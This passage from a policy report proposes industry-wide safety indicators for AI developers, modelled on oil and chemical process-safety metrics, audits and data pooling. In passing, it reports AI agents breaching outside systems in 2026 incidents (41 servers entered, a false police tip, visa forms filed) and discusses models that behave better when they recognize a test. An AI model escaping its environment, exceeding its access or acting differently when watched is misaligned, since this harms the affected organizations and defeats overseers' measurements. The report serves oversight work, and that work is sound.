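Real cases are often ambiguous in this way. OpenAI's decision not to disclose its agents' posts on a German wiki kept the episode out of public view, but the company may have been honestly interpreting a vague category. According to Hoefer's article, Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, the same month in which it disclosed the false police tip. Nothing published suggests that the offering affected when Anthropic looked for the incident or reported it. But a share sale gives any company a reason to prefer late discovery, so investors could ask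 when the company last searched its records.

### When the model recognizes a test

Some indicators can mislead even when nobody intends them to, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks and 4% of the tests it mistakes for real tasks, but never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes half of the tests, its measured rate is 2%. If its successor recognizes three-quarters of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, even though both models misbehave equally often in real tasks.

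A test can also overstate risk. Anthropic's faulty hacking task may exaggerate what its newer models would do in a real system, because the models had recognized that they were in a simulation.

A developer could report separate results for runs where the model mentions being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Comparing the model's behavior in tests and in monitored real work is more informative. If misbehavior falls in tests but not in real work, and monitoring has stayed the same, the test has probably become a less useful indicator.

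### Checking the records from outside

Among the remedies, comparing independent records has the best evidence from industry, because it has repeatedly exposed missing injuries. An AI developer could compare the breaches its monitor finds with those that appear in outside organizations' logs or in a separate audit. If the two methods miss events independently of each other, the total is roughly

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

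If a monitor finds 30 breaches, an audit finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. The lists contain 38 different breaches, so both methods have probably missed about 12. If the two methods tend to miss the same hard-to-detect breaches, the true total is higher.

Pairing indicators applies the same idea with less work. A falling breach count is more believable if review coverage and the catch rate for planted violations have held steady. This requires both figures, so a board should treat an empty row, like those in BP's 2009 report, as a bad result.

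Audits of a random sample have a long history. By 2009 OSHA's *Analysis of Recordkeeping Audits* (2009) was the eleventh in a series on employers' injury records, so such audits are clearly practicable. That doesn't prove they make records more honest, and GAO found serious weaknesses in how OSHA ran them:

- OSHA audited about 250 of roughly 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year, so an average site could expect an audit about once in 520 years.
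- The audits came about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or forgotten the details.
- Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, although interviews were the only evidence that did not come from the employer.

An audit of an AI developer should take place within weeks, because an auditor who arrived two years late might find no logs. The auditor should choose the sample from raw logs rather than from a list of incidents prepared by the company, which leaves out whatever the company missed.

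Auditors also have to sample the right records. If one run in 10,000 contains an unrecorded breach, a random sample of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including one. Sampling dismissed alerts is more effective. If staff have wrongly dismissed 5% of them, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one mistake. Auditors should still look at some runs that raised no alert, since a developer could otherwise escape scrutiny by making its monitor less sensitive.

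Having outsiders classify borderline events would take those decisions away from people with an interest in the result. At Transocean, the manager responsible for a rig assigned the first severity score to its incidents, subject to company review. At an AI developer, an outside reviewer could assign the tier for every event that staff want to exclude, merge or downgrade. The oil industry offers a partial precedent. By July 2012, the American Petroleum Institute had posted at least 25 clarifications on classifying Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, so companies did not have to settle every unclear case alone, though they still classify their own events. There is no good evidence on how much outside classification would change the counts.

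The developer should also publish each reclassification, with the old tier, the new tier, the reason and the person who approved it. Transocean's severity rate shows why this matters. The published rate rose slightly, from 34.0 in 2008 to 35.4 in 2010, but the company had adopted a stricter method in 2009. Under that method, the 2008 rate would have been 43.5, so the rate had fallen by 2010. Readers could not know that until the company disclosed the recalculation during its correspondence with the SEC.

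### Getting people to report

Auditors work from logs, but staff may notice things that no log contains, such as a manager's instruction to postpone a search. Some research supports protecting people who report. Of four studies that GAO reviewed in 2012, three found that workers were more likely to report injuries or accidents where the safety culture was good. All four had limitations, such as non-random samples.

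US law forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting injuries, yet 67% of the practitioners in the 2009 survey had seen workers who feared discipline for doing so. In the study by Probst and colleagues, 47% of eligible injuries went unreported even where the climate was good. An AI developer should therefore also give staff a way to report to someone outside their own management, and tell them what happened to each report.

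A daily quota for staff reports would be a mistake, as Transocean's cards showed. The developer could instead track how many reports led to a confirmed finding or a repair, and how many serious events staff knew about but did not report.

A legal safe harbor addresses a different fear, that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. It could make company lawyers less cautious, but it would not change the incentives of a manager who wants to protect a launch date. GovAI has proposed a pilot, so there are no results yet on whether a safe harbor would lead AI developers to report more.

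### Whether to tie pay to safety indicators

Hopkins favors tying some pay to process safety. He argues that bonuses direct managers' attention, so a bonus plan that rewards profit and low injury rates draws it away from major hazards.

BP's experience before Macondo fits that argument. The Chemical Safety Board found that performance contracts for people connected with the well had personal-injury measures but no goals for improving process safety. A former vice president of drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets rose. His successor's contract also had cost goals and no process safety goals. Taking safety out of the bonus plan would have left the cost targets in place.

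Any payment for a low event count gives people a reason to lower the count, whether or not safety improves. It also rewards luck, since a year without Tier 1 events can happen by chance. Boards can override a bad formula, but they may do so inconsistently. Transocean's compensation committee canceled its top executives' entire bonuses after four deaths in 2009, then paid part of the safety bonus after nine deaths in 2010.

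On balance, no one's pay should depend on a low number of breaches or near misses. The evidence that such rewards suppress reporting is inconclusive, but the rewards offer little benefit when serious events are too rare for anyone to measure improvement. By 2012, one of OSHA's programs for employers with exemplary safety systems already barred its members from rewarding workers for low injury rates.

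Hopkins's argument still applies to safety work that an independent party can check. A developer could tie part of its executives' bonuses to the share of fixes for high-risk problems that pass an outside retest, or to the share of violations planted by outsiders that the company catches. Executives could try to influence these measures too, for instance by rating fewer problems as high-risk, so the outside reviewer should also approve the risk ratings. The company could hold back part of the bonus for two or three years and cancel it if the executive had concealed an event. Canceling it merely because an old breach was discovered would give executives a reason not to look for one.

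## Collecting and comparing indicators across companies

A company is less able to report only flattering numbers when an outside body collects the same figures from every company on the same form. Oil and chemical companies already report this way through their trade associations.

### How oil and chemical companies pool their data

Each spring, API asks companies with US refineries or petrochemical plants, members or not, to report the previous year's Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. According to slides from API (2024), it shares a spreadsheet with the refiners' association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), so a company in both surveys submits its data once. The company gives each site's location, capacity and hours worked. For each event, it gives the date, the equipment and material involved, what the plant was doing, the consequences and up to three causes. API does not collect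 Tier 3 or Tier 4 figures.

Participating companies get an aggregate report covering five years and a benchmark report comparing their own record with the industry's. The public gets one page of totals and rates, plus whatever each company publishes about itself. The companies' own figures don't always use the tiers. Equinor, for example, reported six oil and gas leaks in 2025, down from seven, and graded them by how fast the material escaped (JPT's *Equinor Reports Increase in Safety for 2025*).

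The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) runs a similar program for drilling and production. Its guide, Report 456, adopts API's definitions of Tier 1 and Tier 2. IOGP (2026) ranks companies by their Tier 1 rates but replaces their names with two-letter codes, which change every year. Readers can see how far apart the best and worst companies are but can't follow one company over time.

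IOGP also counts sabotage separately. It excluded six Tier 1 sabotage events from its 2024 total and 52 from its 2015 total. An AI pool could do the same with incidents involving hijacked agents, which would keep attacks visible without mixing them into the main rate.

### What the published rates show

The table gives events per million hours worked. API publishes its rates per 200,000 hours, so the refining figures here are five times the published ones.

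| Year | US refining, Tier 1 | US refining, Tier 2 | IOGP, Tier 1 | IOGP, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 2016 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 2017 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 2018 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 2019 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 2020 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 2021 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
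| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 2024 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 0.29 | 0.68 | Flat | Higher |

The last two entries come from Frost (2026), in *Safety Directorate Reflections*, who describes IOGP's 2025 results without giving the rates.

API's five-year average for Tier 1 has fallen by 26% since 2015, the first year it covered a full five years, although it has risen slightly since 2020. API reports a fall of 33% since 2012 and says the average has leveled off recently, but its 2012 figure covers only two years, one of them the unusually bad 2011.

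AFPM's *Health & Safety* makes the stronger claim that Tier 1 rates have halved in a decade. This could be right, since its figure includes petrochemical plants. For refineries alone, the size of the drop depends heavily on the years chosen. The rate fell by 40% between 2015 and 2025 but by only 16% between 2014 and 2024.

API warns readers not to rely on year-to-year changes. US refineries had 90 Tier 1 events in 2024 and 77 in 2025, a difference that chance could easily produce. Annual comparisons would be even less reliable for half a dozen AI developers than for 92 refineries.

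IOGP's Tier 1 rate fell by almost a third between 2022 and 2024 because reported work hours rose by 48% while the number of events hardly changed (182 and 188). The companies may have done much more work without more accidents, or the added hours may have come from less hazardous operations.

The refining rate for 2024 is about four times IOGP's, but that doesn't mean oil wells are four times safer, because an hour of work on a drilling site involves different equipment and hazards from an hour in a refinery. Comparing AI developers would raise the same problem if one mostly ran short coding tasks and another ran hacking tests that lasted for days.

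### When the definitions change

API has revised its standard three times, and each revision makes the trend harder to interpret. The second edition, in April 2016, changed the categories for released materials, and IOGP adopted the changes that November (HSE Now's *Revised Report From IOGP Focuses on Process-Safety KPIs*). IOGP also raised the cost threshold for a Tier 1 fire from $25,000 to $100,000, starting with its 2017 data.

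A higher threshold should reduce the Tier 1 count. IOGP's rate fell from 0.16 to 0.13 but returned to 0.16 a year later. The US refining rate fell by 42% in 2016 and rose by 31% in 2017. Neither series has a lasting step change that could be attributed to the new rules.

The effect of the 2021 revision, which moved some acid and base releases out of Tier 1, is no easier to detect. The refining rate fell from 0.39 in 2021 to 0.34 in 2022, but a drop of that size could be due to chance. IOGP applied its own revised guide to events from 2023, and its Tier 2 rate fell that year from 0.37 to 0.31. But the number of companies reporting also rose from 47 to 52, which could explain the fall instead.

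A fourth edition came out in August 2026. API (2026) says this edition adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and improves how companies assess the hazard of releases that don't ignite. The $100,000 and $2,500 thresholds used earlier for refinery fires and the illustrative AI tiers come from the third edition.

### What a pool needs

API's slides list four conditions for a statistically valid indicator: a consistent definition, enough data, a common denominator and a fairly stable group of reporting companies. A definition also needs worked examples. API's standard includes about 100, most of which began as questions from users.

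Participation in IOGP's program is voluntary, so its figures depend on which companies take part. In 2024, its main figures left out three fatal Tier 1 events because the companies involved had not joined the process safety survey. IOGP knew of these events only from a separate survey. A pooled dataset for AI developers should therefore name those that decline to take part, or their worst events could also be left out without readers knowing.

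The organization that collects the indicators has to check them. IOGP asks companies to complete a questionnaire on how well their data match its definitions, and its staff question unusual figures. Industry experts then review the data without seeing company names. IOGP may exclude a figure that looks wrong if the company can't confirm it.

Published rates need checking, even when the arithmetic is simple. API's table gives the 2011 Tier 2 rate as 0.2861, while its chart gives 0.2681. Recalculating the rate from the event count and the hours implied by the Tier 1 rate gives about 0.268, so the table almost certainly swaps two digits.

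These checks can't catch events that a company never recorded, so anyone collecting AI data would also need reports from the organizations whose systems the agents entered.

### Half a dozen companies

Replacing names with codes hides identities fairly well among IOGP's 48 companies, but it would do little to hide those of six AI developers. Anyone who read about a developer whose agents had entered 41 servers in July 2026 would know it was OpenAI. A developer could also subtract its own events from the total and learn a good deal about its rivals.

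One large developer can also dominate the total. In this invented example, company A has 700,000 runs a year and each of five smaller companies has 60,000:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Company A: Tier 2 events | 7 | 21 |
| Each smaller company: Tier 2 events | 6 | 3 |
| All six: events per 100,000 runs | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Median company: events per 100,000 runs | 10 | 5 |

The combined rate is almost unchanged, although A's rate tripled and every other company's halved. The median shows the improvement at the smaller companies but not the deterioration at A. The collector should publish both figures and tell A privately how far its record differs from the others.

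Small pools also face problems under competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another. For example, guidance that US antitrust agencies issued for health care companies in 1996 and withdrew in 2023 protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were over three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. Six AI developers would have met the five-company minimum, but company A, with 70% of the runs, would have exceeded the 25% limit.

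Breach counts are less sensitive than prices, but the denominator of the breach rate, the number of agent runs, is a trade secret. Competitors could use it to infer how heavily a developer uses its agents and perhaps how fast its research is growing. The collector could receive exact figures and publish only a range, such as 500,000 to 1 million runs. Readers could then distinguish a rate of 1 from a rate of 10, but not from a rate of 1.5.

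### Separate breaches and a shared contractor

Breaches at four AI companies in 2026 reportedly trace back to tests run with one contractor, Irregular, which builds security tests for AI models. The companies disclosed them separately over about seven weeks. Anthropic traces its four hacking-test incidents to one outside partner's faulty setup, which supports the part of this claim that concerns Anthropic. Another company's breach should go in the same group only if that company's statement identifies the same partner and a similar fault. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents instead got out through OpenAI's own internal software service.

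Pooling data is a good way to find a shared cause of this kind. When API and AFPM reviewed their combined data, they added more detailed categories for piping and causes, and set up groups to work on topics such as equipment integrity. A form for AI breaches would need separate fields for who built the test environment and who ran it.

Suppose six developers pool a year of test runs, with these invented results:

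| Who built the environment | Runs | Breaches | Breaches per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor X | 5,000 | 4, at four companies | 80 |
| Other contractors | 45,000 | 2 | 4.4 |
| The developers themselves | 150,000 | 6 | 4.0 |

Each of the four affected companies sees one breach in about 1,250 runs with X. At the overall rate of 6 per 100,000, that would happen by chance about one time in 14, so none has a strong reason to suspect X. But combined, the four companies have four breaches in 5,000 runs with X, which would happen by chance less than one time in 3,000.

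The comparison would be unfair if X ran all the hardest tests, so the collector should check whether similar tests built by others had fewer breaches. The collector would also need the number of runs for each contractor, because otherwise the busiest contractor would usually look the most dangerous.

An annual survey like API's would be too slow for this purpose. The collector would not learn of a July 2026 breach until spring 2027, and by then the contractor might have run thousands more tests. Developers would need to send a short notice of each serious breach within days and save the full statistics for the annual survey.

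The contractor may be the first to see the pattern, since it works with several developers, but confidentiality terms could stop it from telling them. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. A developer could include a clause in every testing contract that allows the contractor to notify the pool.

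### Which existing channels could produce a rate

Several bodies receive or publish information about AI incidents, but none appears to collect both the events and the activity behind them.

| Channel | What it collects | What the public gets | Could it yield a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and NSA | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses | Whatever developers choose to publish | Only with near-complete participation and a count of runs |
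| California | Critical safety incidents | An anonymized annual summary, from 2027 | No, because the threshold is high and there is no count of runs |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents | No regular count by company | No, because developers report incidents but not runs |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities and threats that members share with one another | General lessons and guidance | Not at present |
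| Outside scorecards | Published policies and companies' answers to questions | Grades for named companies | No, because grades don't count events |

The voluntary federal channel has the most suitable scope because it includes near misses and covers training and testing. The Vanguard USA reported that the agencies also want developers to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. NIST can't fine anyone, so developers should find it easier to be candid. But their reports won't be comparable until the agencies define a "significant" action.

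NIST plans to study what information about AI incidents organizations need to share, although its road map sets no deadlines (MeriTalk). Workshop participants also asked for a common reporting format. If NIST adds a field for the number of runs, its reports could be used to calculate incidents per run.

California's first summary may contain few incidents or none, since even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. If it contains any, readers will probably recognize them from news coverage despite the anonymity.

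Like API, the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that its members already trust with sensitive information, so it would be a practical choice to collect data for confidential benchmarks. Outsiders would have more reason to doubt figures it published, because the companies being measured also fund it. API has the same weakness, but regulators and neighbors can see a fire at a member company's site for themselves.

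The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Independent reviewers grade companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, using public documents and a questionnaire. No company scored above a C+ in either of the two 2025 editions. The grades help readers compare what companies have promised and disclosed, but a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without changing how its agents behave. The Institute could make its questionnaire more useful by asking how many Tier 1 events and agent runs each company had, and what share of activity its monitors review.

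### The unofficial count for 2026

There is no official count, so the closest figure to an industry total comes from the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, who counted roughly 30 accounts that four companies disclosed between July and October. Including other documented instances, the executive put the total at "most likely over 80".

The article includes no list of cases and no counting rule, and its author's company sells security products. His figures are still plausible, because the total depends so much on the unit. Three well-known cases are enough to show this:

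| Case | Accounts | Events under the 30-day grouping rule | Systems entered or forms filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Anthropic's malicious package | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Visa applications | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 76 |

The four companies have not published how many runs they carried out, so readers can't convert the tally into a rate. Readers can't use it to rank the companies either, since one company may have disclosed more cases only because it searched its records more thoroughly.

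### Public rankings and confidential benchmarks

A public ranking would give customers, investors and regulators a simple comparison and might push the worst company to improve, but luck would decide much of the order. Suppose six developers are equally safe and each averages two Tier 1 events a year. In any given year, there is a 58% chance that at least one has no events and a 60% chance that at least one has four or more. A company with no events would rank above one with four, even though both are equally safe.

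Another problem is that a ranking by count would ignore severity. The American Chemistry Council, which uses API's definitions, classed 88% of its members' Tier 1 events as low severity, meaning 0 to 3 points out of 135 (ACC's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026)). The ranking would treat those events the same as a disaster. It would also give every developer a reason to find fewer breaches.

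Confidential benchmarking avoids most of this. A developer could learn that its monitors catch 70% of planted violations while the median company's catch 90%, and fix the problem without a damaging headline. But outsiders couldn't tell whether it had fixed anything. A company could rank near the bottom every year while the public saw only an industry average.

Public regulators can publish small counts without ranking companies. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, reported three near misses with major-accident potential at seven onshore facilities in 2025, down from six in 2024. The drop doesn't prove a trend, because nine incidents would split at least that unevenly between the two years about half the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. But the public still learns that three leaks happened and what kind they were.

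AI developers could follow a similar approach. Each company would publish the facts of each Tier 1 event, along with its monitoring coverage and catch rate. The collector would publish the combined and median Tier 2 rates and privately show each company how its Tier 3 and Tier 4 figures compare with those of other companies. These comparisons would be more meaningful than in the process industries if developers agreed on standard tests, such as a shared set of planted violations.

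Pooling would also make a real trend visible sooner. A developer with two Tier 1 events a year would need 23 years of earlier records to show that its rate had later halved, but six such developers together would need about four years. This assumes that the companies' events are independent. If several developers use the same contractor, one faulty test environment could cause a cluster of breaches that looks like an industry-wide decline in safety, and fixing that environment could look like an improvement.
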